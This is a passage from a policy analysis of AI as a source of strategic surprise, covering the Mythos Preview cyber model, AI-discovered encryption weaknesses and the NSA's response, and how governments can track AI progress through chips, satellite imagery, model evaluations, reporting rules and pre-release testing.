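Official preparations continued for months after the launch. In May the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for chips that spy agencies needed to make full use of the latest models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). In June allied intelligence agencies warned governments and businesses about AI-powered attacks on advanced systems. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said in a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced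 Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had nearly matched the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, though in April Goldstein had cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. Even informed outsiders had badly misjudged what a second American company was about to release.

### The encryption findings

During the summer, at least three companies privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei names Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. None had broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

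The public had only hints of this. Anthropic published its attack on HAWK in July, and two teams set factoring records with AI agents in September. That month, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption, which protects web browsing and messages. Others doubted that companies were already withholding such results, and as late as 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) offered a reason for that doubt.

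By then some of the research had reportedly stopped. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, describes pauses at Anthropic from October and at Google from November, both at the NSA's request. OpenAI reportedly paused too. Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also describes a request but is unsure that every company complied.

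On 8 December, the NSA disputed the claim that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Two days earlier, however, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct code-breaking research. He did not confirm a pause, but his remark suggests that officials were doing more than offering advice.

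The first official warning to the public came on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). Eight technology companies endorsed the advice.

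Officials did not identify the weak algorithms. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that it had received a briefing but could not share the details. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Prince advised people to assume that the problem covered RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another widely used method. Barrett, other reporters and most specialists had no technical account to check. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, leaving everyone else to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs".

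The reassurance did not calm investors. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and that a US official felt the need to say people did not have to hoard food.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI finally described their part in these events in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that tests of unreleased models had led each company's researchers, working separately, to flaws in some of the encryption used online. These flaws are mathematical, so they were present long before AI revealed them. The companies said they had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and consulted officials on what to disclose. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were.

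### The separate lattice papers

Many people confused these private findings with papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Those papers concern lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the new post-quantum standards, and include a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. Independent cryptographers found that the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

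Anthropic and OpenAI say that the private findings are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The private findings weaken systems that the NSA advises organisations to leave, and the published attack does not make the replacements unsafe in practice, so the advice still makes sense.

The dates also suggest that any pause was partial. Anthropic published the lattice papers more than a month after it had reportedly stopped AI-powered cryptography research. It may have finished the work before stopping, or the request may have covered only attacks on systems in use.

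### Were these strategic surprises?

Langan Riekhof and Lin's criteria can apply to a domestic company because a technological surprise does not have to be deliberate. The encryption findings have the stronger claim to be a technological surprise under the other criteria.

| Criterion | Mythos Preview | Encryption findings |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise among people responsible for policy | Possible, but with little public evidence | Likely, since VandeHei says the news "spooked" the NSA |
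| Failed planning assumption | Finding many serious flaws requires scarce experts | Organisations have until about 2030 to replace current encryption |
| Major response | Mostly by companies at first | Urgent official advice, a reported pause and proposed research controls |

Specialists had expected something like Mythos Preview. Adamski said observers had been waiting for such a model for some time, and Yoshua Bengio had noted in late 2025 that advanced AI was starting to find large numbers of unknown flaws. The Pentagon cut off a supplier whose next model its own code-breakers wanted within weeks, which is some evidence that its leaders did not expect such a model so soon. But they may have known what they were giving up and thought the dispute over contract terms mattered more.

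Timing was the main surprise in the encryption case too. Planners already expected quantum computers to break current encryption eventually, and in March Google had brought forward its recommended deadline for replacing it to 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, told Paoletto that the NSA's warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

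The NSA may already have known of some of the weaknesses. Breaking codes is its job, and GCHQ kept its early discovery of public-key cryptography secret for decades. If the NSA did know, the surprise would be that companies had become able to find the weaknesses too, which is still a serious problem for an agency that relied on being the only one to know.

Neither case was a breakout. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used the encryption findings to read a rival's messages. The cases support the fourth premise's claim about being caught unprepared, but not its claim about decisive advantage.

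### If the companies had kept silent

If Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos Preview, the government would probably not have stayed unaware for long, because GPT-5.5 showed similar abilities within weeks. Software companies, however, would have had those weeks less to make repairs. It would have been much worse if OpenAI had also said nothing. Officials might then have first noticed the new capability when a third developer's users carried out attacks with it, or when a foreign model showed it some months later.

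The encryption findings would have been easier to hide, as specific discoveries usually are. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so both would have had to stay quiet. One might have done so to avoid alarming its customers, and the other to keep the government from interfering with its research.

Commercial pressure can also encourage openness. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. The company was preparing to go public at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes. Such a warning reassures officials and also advertises the product, but a company has less to gain from publicising a weakness in encryption that its customers depend on.

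The government's response may affect whether companies report the next discovery. Anthropic has lost nearly two months of research to its pause, according to one of Reuters' sources. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances and the right to see significant code-breaking results first. If companies expect a report to stop their work, they have a reason to delay reporting, or to avoid testing models for abilities they would have to report. A rule could make reporting compulsory, but officials cannot easily tell when a company has chosen not to test for such abilities.

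### If the finder had been foreign

A foreign developer that had built the equivalent of Mythos Preview would have had little reason to brief Washington. If it had shared the model only with its own government, American software companies would have missed the head start that Glasswing gave them. If it had published the weights, attackers and defenders would have obtained the model on the same day, with most of the flaws still unrepaired.

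American companies appear to be ahead, but estimates of the lead vary. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind. US officials believed in August that the lead was roughly six months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These estimates describe models in general and are less informative about who will reach a single mathematical result first. A laboratory with a slightly weaker model could find a weakness first if it happened to try a better approach.

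The warning margin gives a rough idea of what a foreign discovery could mean. Suppose that American companies found the weaknesses at the start of July 2026 and that a rival, three to six months behind, found them independently. If the rival could use them at once, D would be three to six months. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own encryption by the end of June 2027, which makes R about 12 months:

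W = 3 − 12 = −9 months

W = 6 − 12 = −6 months

The rival would need longer to turn a mathematical weakness into a working attack, perhaps much longer, since the American companies thought they would need a great deal of computing power. The two companies would be ready in time only if this step took the rival at least six to nine months. Most armed forces would need more time than that because, as Sabin notes, some equipment has its encryption built in for its whole working life.

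This calculation also starts with an American discovery that gave officials an early sign. If the foreign laboratory had been first, they might have had no sign. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can decrypt it. New encryption cannot protect those copies. A message that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if nobody can break its original encryption in that time.

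### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that governments should encourage this research and control only how researchers disclose dangerous results (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She reasons that usually nobody can prove that an encryption method is secure, so confidence in it grows as capable people try to break it and fail. AI gives them a stronger tool for these attempts, and for finding the limits of what any attack can achieve.

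Goldwasser accepts that a discovery that threatens systems in use may need to stay private while experts assess it and organisations replace the weak method. Delaying discovery is different, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and if legitimate researchers stop, their adversaries may find the same weakness first. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the argument in their joint statement.

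The government's best reply is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A pause would leave less to steal, and AI companies have poor records of keeping secrets. Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of its own code on 31 March, a week before it announced Mythos Preview. A pause could therefore help if a rival is much more likely to steal the result than to find it independently.

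The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI count against that assumption. If two companies with similar models found weaknesses independently, a third may do so when its models become good enough. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and expects foreign companies to do whatever research Americans cannot. But the two American companies share a labour market and many methods, so their discoveries are weaker evidence about what a Chinese laboratory would find.

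A two-month pause is about two-thirds of a 90-day lead, or a third of a six-month one. It would use up less of the companies' general lead than that, because they can keep improving their models while they pause work on cryptography. But they would lose time to find further weaknesses and warn people about them.

Security clearances would also slow the work because AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the most sensitive projects. One of Reuters' sources said that some cryptographers outside the United States could even lose access to their own results if the government classified them. In the 1990s, the US government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

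The case for a pause also depends on which systems it covers. If researchers stopped looking for weaknesses in RSA for a few months, that might allow time to replace it, though somebody else could find a weakness in the meantime. A pause would be harder to defend for lattice cryptography, because governments are asking everyone to adopt it and a flaw would be much easier to fix before it is widely used.

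## What can be observed from outside

The fifth premise, that a state must observe civilian AI progress, depends partly on what a state can learn without the developer's help, since a foreign laboratory has little reason to report its discoveries to Washington. It also depends on whether watching the armed forces alone would give equally early warning.

Much of the evidence is public. Some of it, such as research papers, may appear years before a capability exists. Tests of released models come afterwards.

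### Papers and patents

Research papers show which methods a country's researchers are working on and who works with whom, sometimes many years before a weapon appears. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a way to calculate how the edges of an object scatter radio waves. American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft, as the National Academies note. The paper had been public for almost two decades when the F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, but few readers could have guessed what it would lead to.

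Counting papers can also reveal shifts in researchers' attention. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) suggests that governments track public research on topics such as recognising pedestrians across several cameras or attacking software automatically. A sudden rise in papers on AI for cyber attack might prompt a government to spend more on cyber defence.

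Leading AI companies now withhold many of their methods, so outsiders learn less from papers than they used to. A sudden halt in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A halt is weaker evidence of military work in AI, because companies also stop publishing to protect their profits.

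Patents appear later than papers because patent offices usually keep an application secret for 18 months. Competitors often match a new AI capability in six months, before the patent application is public.

### Hiring and movement of researchers

Author lists, online CVs and job adverts show where skilled people work and what employers want them to do. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. They found that more than half had never left China to study or work, which was useful evidence that China could train leading AI researchers at home. The study came out about three months after DeepSeek's R1 model, but some of the papers had been public for more than a year.

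People usually have to join a project months or years before it produces anything, so hiring can be an early sign. How much it reveals about military plans depends on the employer, and a missile maker advertising for computer vision specialists reveals more than an internet company doing so. This indicator misses people who change projects without changing employers, and it stops working if a laboratory no longer names authors on its papers.

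### Chip purchases

A developer needs chips before it can train a large model, and chips are physical goods that companies make, ship and declare to customs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Epoch AI assumes chips go into use about three months after they are sold. Training then takes weeks or months, so a large purchase may come half a year or more before the model it makes possible.

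Chips that a country makes for itself don't appear in import records, but analysts can estimate output from the supply of a scarce component. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms struggle to make. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply. This is reassuring for the United States, but the shortage may turn out not to be a firm limit, as happened with Soviet uranium and DeepSeek's chips.

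Counting chip purchases also leaves out rented chips. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much computing it rents from cloud companies. If the companies track this, they don't publish it or, as far as the author knows, tell the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a "know your customer" scheme, which would require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

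### Satellite images and power supply

The largest data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's public tracker covered 13 of the largest American sites when it started in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that by 3 December 2026 the tracker covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 30 to 79 per cent, so the share it misses is known only roughly.

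Analysts recognise an AI data centre by its cooling equipment, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and their fans, which indicate how much heat the site can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so this gives an estimate of the power available to the computing equipment:

computing power supply = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

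Analysts can estimate the number of chips in a data centre from its visible cooling equipment. They calculate the cooling capacity, adjust for heat from lights and power equipment, and divide the result by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

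Epoch AI thinks its estimates of computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. It has made larger errors, such as at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

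The main advantage of this method is its lead time. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so cleared land can give roughly that much notice. But plans change, and some sites stall halfway.

Images can also reveal errors and omissions in what companies report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the builder, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and in August the steel still appeared to be only nearing completion. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site when the company had been seeking permits for 15, so an observer relying on the permit applications would have underestimated the site's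 power supply.

The Federation considers satellite images good for tracking construction but poor for finding unknown sites or seeing what happens inside a finished one. In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted that images could reveal much about the number or type of chips. Epoch AI's results partly answer that doubt, but Epoch AI also relies on permits, company statements and sales data, which are harder to get in some countries, including China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese site with an estimated 170 megawatts of power for computing and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100 chips, about one-eighteenth that of Colossus 2.

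### Military procurement notices

Procurement notices are the most direct public evidence of what an armed force wants AI for, and they also show which firms it buys from. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University analysed 343 contracts for AI equipment that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. Such records usually appear after the civilian advance but before the military system is in service, because the supplier still has to deliver it and soldiers have to learn to use it.

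Armies keep their most sensitive purchases secret, and they don't need to issue a tender for something free. A cyber unit can download an open-weight model and run it on computers it already owns, leaving no purchase for an outsider to find.

Watching armed forces alone might be enough to detect the build-up of a large drone force. Tenders, factories and exercises would probably give a year or more of warning, even to an observer who knew nothing about civilian AI. For cyber attack, the military signs may be invisible or come too late, and the public progress of AI models may be the only early evidence. The fifth premise is therefore much stronger for software than for hardware.

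### Tests of released models

Governments can also test a foreign model once its developer releases it. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results suggested that it was about as good as American models released two months earlier.

CAISI compares models by a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question, and estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The probability that a model completes a task is:

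p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of completing a given task were roughly 14 times as high.

The two estimates differ mainly because CAISI used different tests, some of them private. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and Claude scored 60.

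British testers found something similar to CAISI's result for V4 Pro. On a simulated corporate network, AISI found that V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then. The British result matters because CAISI, as an American agency, might seem to have an interest in finding Chinese models weak. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying it was clear that "American AI dominates". However, CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results.

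Tests of open-weight models can be quick. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 22 days after the model's release. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it did not need to use Z.ai's service. Testers of a closed foreign model would have to send their questions to the developer, which could recognise them or withdraw access.

Assessments made soon after a release can be less complete. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later, before the weights were public. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so they based the model's overall cyber score on a single benchmark. Kimi K3 did badly on that benchmark but completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in one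 of ten attempts, which an analyst who saw only the benchmark result might have missed.

Agencies sometimes count downloads. NIST reported that people downloaded an earlier Moonshot model a tenth as often as DeepSeek's R1 in the first month. Download counts are decent evidence of popularity but very weak evidence of military use, since an army needs only one copy.

Tests of released models cannot give early warning of a rival's secret model, or of a public model that an army has secretly adapted. They are more useful to a state whose own companies are ahead, because it already knows what the frontier models can do and mainly needs to know when others will have the same ability. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as advance notice of when a capability will be available without the safeguards on closed models.

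### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, of Anthropic, wanted governments to collect such evidence continuously. In 2021 governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts when a problem arose. Whittlestone and Clark considered this too slow, and compared AI with the economy, which governments manage using regular statistics such as inflation.

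One proposal is for governments to work out how to measure aspects of AI, such as the skill of image-recognition software, and then repeat the measurements to detect changes. Governments would track research activity, the performance of AI systems, and inputs such as computing power and data. Changes in inputs may give earlier warning than changes in performance. By comparing trends, a government might notice that tools for attacking software were improving faster than tools for defending it.

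Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should set the goals and keep the core data, although outside researchers could do some of the work. They also worried that a government might set up a measurement office whose results nobody used, so they recommended starting with small projects that a particular part of government had asked for.

Governments have since built much of this, particularly for testing. UK AISI has tracked AI's cyber skills since 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and started to complete expert-level ones in 2025. CAISI does similar work in the United States.

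The best public tracking of chips and data centres comes from Epoch AI, a private research group. Intelligence agencies may have better figures. A ChinaTalk article expresses hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's computing power, which suggests that even specialists do not know whether it does.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without their monitoring scheme, new AI systems would surprise policymakers, who would respond with hurried laws, and companies would pay for measurement that suited them. Governments built part of the scheme and were still surprised, first by R1 and then by the encryption findings. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of Epoch AI's benchmarks, which is a mild example of the second prediction. Better measurement from outside would probably not have revealed the encryption findings, because Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments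 to examine only what an ordinary customer could obtain.

### Better algorithms leave little physical trace

A developer that finds a more efficient training method can build a stronger model in the same building with the same chips. Nothing changes in a satellite image or a customs record. Epoch AI expects the Horinger site to grow from the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips to 141,000 by early 2028, which is a 1.7-fold increase in about 15 months. If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls sixfold a year, better algorithms would have an effect equivalent to a ninefold increase over the same period:

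6^1.25 ≈ 9.4

Even the cautious estimate of a threefold annual fall would give an effect of about fourfold. On either estimate, most of the improvement would be invisible from above. The true figure may be lower, because the comparison assumes that Huawei's customers get the full benefit of new methods, and some methods work best at larger scales.

Efficient methods can also make a project too small to notice. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Those chips would have drawn only about 3 megawatts, and Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Satellite tracking is therefore much better at identifying who could advance the frontier through scale than who could match last year's frontier, which may be enough for some military purposes.

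### A general data centre does not reveal its purpose

Hickey points out that computing power set aside for climate modelling could also run simulations for military planning. The building would look the same from above in either case. Unlike a missile silo, which has one obvious purpose, a data centre can switch from civilian to military work within minutes, and can do both at once.

Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses even the American data centres, because companies rent computing from each other under secret contracts. China also has many sites to check. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites an official Chinese count of 633 large data centres in 2023, as well as 14 national supercomputing centres. A few may show signs of military use, such as military guards or a location inside a base, but an army that wanted to avoid attention could rent space in an ordinary data centre.

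External evidence is much better at showing a rival's capacity than its intentions. A state that wants to know the purpose of a data centre needs spies, intercepted messages or an agreement on inspections.

### Five important developments in a thousand

The volume of evidence is another problem. Langan Riekhof and Lin say that papers, patents and international trade provide "ample early warning" of new technologies, and that the hard part is sorting the important developments from the rest.

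Suppose that 1,000 AI developments a year seem worth a look and that 5 of them matter for national security. A screening system catches 80 per cent of the important ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. These figures are invented, and the system is probably better than any real one. It correctly flags 4 developments and misses 1. It also flags about 50 of the 995 that do not matter:

4 ÷ (4 + 50) ≈ 7 per cent

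So about 13 of every 14 alarms are false, even though the system sounds accurate. The reason is that important developments are so rare.

| Screen | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 4 | 50 | 7% | 1 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 5 | 50 | 9% | 0 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 4 | 10 | 29% | 1 |
| First screen, then an expert review of equal accuracy | 3.2 | 2.5 | 56% | 1.8 |

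Catching every important development barely improves the share of alarms that are true. Expert review improves it a lot, but the experts also reject some true alarms, so the state misses almost two of the five important developments. The last row also assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent of the screen's, but both may share a mistaken assumption.

Collecting more material can make the problem worse. If the number of developments doubled and the number of important ones stayed the same, the first screen would produce about 100 false alarms. AI tools can help sort the material, but Hickey notes that they also make it easier to produce misleading information. It is unclear which effect will be larger.

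The National Academies conclude that a state can reduce the risk of technological surprise but cannot remove it, partly because there are too many pieces of information to connect. Handel had argued in 1987 that good intelligence work could prevent such surprise.

### Experts are the scarce resource

Specialists have to check the alarms, and this can be slow. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to confirm that one AI-discovered attack on a cipher was correct. If all 54 alarms needed as much work, they would occupy nine specialists for a full year, mostly on false alarms. Specialists also can't easily fill in for one another, since someone who can judge a result in cryptography probably can't judge one in drone navigation.

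The National Academies studied how well the US Army uses its experts and found that the army does a fair amount of work on possible futures but does not regularly use the results to decide which research to fund. Different commands handle each stage, from identifying a need to testing the equipment, and they pass work along more than they collaborate. Its committee looked at more than 30 job adverts for the army's science and technology staff. Fewer than 10 per cent listed collaboration as a desired skill, and none listed it as a duty.

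Job adverts are weak evidence about collaboration, because people can collaborate without mentioning it in an advert. A more serious problem is that forecasts don't influence funding, since correctly identifying a threat achieves little if the budget does not change.

The committee also believes that private investment is orders of magnitude higher than the army's in some of the fields the army studies. Many of the people best able to judge an advance in those fields presumably work for companies. The army could consult them, but it would still need staff who could tell good advice from salesmanship, and it might gradually lose those staff if it stopped doing its own research and only bought finished products. This is a good argument for some military research even in fields where companies are far ahead.

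### Red teams, scenarios and dissenters

A red team is a group that plays the adversary. Langan Riekhof and Lin want scientists and engineers on such teams to work under a rival's constraints and, where possible, build prototypes. Before R1, for example, a red team could have tried to train a strong model on the chips China was still allowed to buy, and might have found the same workarounds as DeepSeek. Such an exercise tests an assumption directly, which reading more Chinese papers may not do. It can fail if the players know too little about the rival and act as they would themselves, a mistake called mirror imaging.

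In scenario exercises, officials work through an imagined surprise, which is useful even if they don't predict the right one. The National Academies recommend that the army rehearse its response to a technological surprise as it would an operation, because practice reveals gaps in plans and reduces the initial shock. In terms of the warning margin, rehearsal shortens R, the time a state needs to respond, even if the warning comes no earlier, so it is probably the most dependable of these methods.

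A dissenting analyst is assigned to argue against the accepted view. American and Israeli intelligence have had units of such analysts for decades, but Israel's did not prevent the surprise of October 2023. Colleagues may learn to ignore someone whose job is to disagree, and a dissenter who is always worried adds to the false alarms. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest giving policymakers a dissenter too, who would make them plan for unlikely events. This would at least address the cases in which leaders received a warning and did nothing.

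The case for all three methods rests mainly on past failures and plausible reasoning, and it is hard to measure how many surprises they prevent. But they cost little compared with weapons, so they would be worthwhile even if they prevented only a few.

### When false alarms feed an arms race

A state that watches closely will sometimes see a threat that does not exist. In 2002 US intelligence judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, partly because Iraq had used such weapons before and had obstructed inspectors. After the invasion, US forces found no such programme. Langan Riekhof and Lin count the absence of this threat as a strategic surprise.

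False alarms can also lead both sides to build weapons that neither would otherwise want. If American analysts mistake a commercial data centre for a military one, the United States may expand its own military AI. Chinese analysts would then see a real expansion and might recommend a response, which would appear to confirm the original American assessment.

Better observation can also calm fears. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961, pictures from the first spy satellites had helped US intelligence cut its estimate of missiles in place to between 10 and 25. The correction did not stop the United States from going on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Epoch AI's low estimates of Huawei's output could similarly calm fears today if officials pay as much attention to reassuring evidence as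 to alarming evidence.

The danger depends partly on how a state responds to a weak signal. Repairing software, replacing old encryption or funding a small research project does little harm if the alarm is false, and gives a rival little reason to feel threatened. The National Academies argue that a missed innovation is more likely to damage national security than a failed one, which supports taking small steps like these. Buying thousands of new weapons is much harder to reverse, so a state should wait for better evidence first, even if it loses some warning time.

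## What can be learned inside companies

For weeks or months, evidence of Claude Mythos Preview and the encryption findings existed only inside AI companies. Neither outside observers nor anyone watching the armed forces could have seen it. To get earlier warning of such advances, a state has to learn about unreleased models, developers' internal use of models, and unpublished discoveries.

A government can usually get this information only from companies that are subject to its laws or willing to cooperate. American officials can't send testers into a Chinese laboratory. But they can use what they learn from American companies to roughly forecast what rivals will have, since other developers usually match a leading general-purpose model within three to ten months.

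### The 2023 reporting order

The United States briefly required companies to report on large AI training runs. President Joe Biden imposed the requirement by executive order in October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. The order covered current and planned runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies also had to report how they protected the model weights and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024 but never issued the final rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

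A company knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before the run starts, so a reporting requirement triggered by computation can alert officials very early. However, they would not learn what the model will be able to do. From a report filed before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, officials could have learned only that the company was building something large.

The threshold also misses efficient models. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each active weight and each token of training text. For DeepSeek's V3, this gives:

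6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about one-thirtieth of the threshold, so the order would not have covered V3 even if an American company had trained it.

### Testing before release

CAISI and the UK's AISI test some models before release. CAISI's predecessor reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions gives a better idea of what a hostile state could do with stolen weights.

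Both institutes depend on developers' consent. The developer chooses which model to submit and when, and may never submit one it means to keep for itself. Testers can also miss capabilities they aren't looking for. A team measuring hacking skill would not necessarily discover that a model could weaken RSA, and specialists might need weeks to establish that it could.

In 2026 the US government added a more formal review. Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the central role to the NSA, whose director uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. They may then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to improve their defences.

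The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which can be much earlier than the public release used in some summaries, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic announced partners' access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a full 30-day review would have started on 8 March, at about the time the company finished training. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). A 90-day review would have started on 7 January, probably before Anthropic had a finished model to test, so officials would have lost little from the shorter period in this case.

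The 30-day review starts only if a company plans to share its model, so it never starts for a model kept in-house. The order also doesn't cover discoveries people make with the models, so a company could submit every model on time and still not disclose a weakness it had found in RSA.

Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order for still leaving releases up to the companies. The order does rule out any mandatory licence or pre-clearance, but VandeHei's report that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models suggests that officials are stricter in practice. It is unclear what power they relied on, but a company that hopes for government contracts may find it hard to refuse an informal request.

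### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor then makes an independent assessment, and an independent board committee receives all the reports.

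The monitoring starts during training, so it could produce evidence earlier than most outside tests, but that evidence stays inside the company. The accord does not mention reporting to the government, and its stated purpose is to give companies, customers and the public confidence in the technology. If a company had just discovered how to weaken the internet's encryption, an auditor could correctly find that every control was working, and officials would not learn of the discovery.

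The companies have since agreed deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
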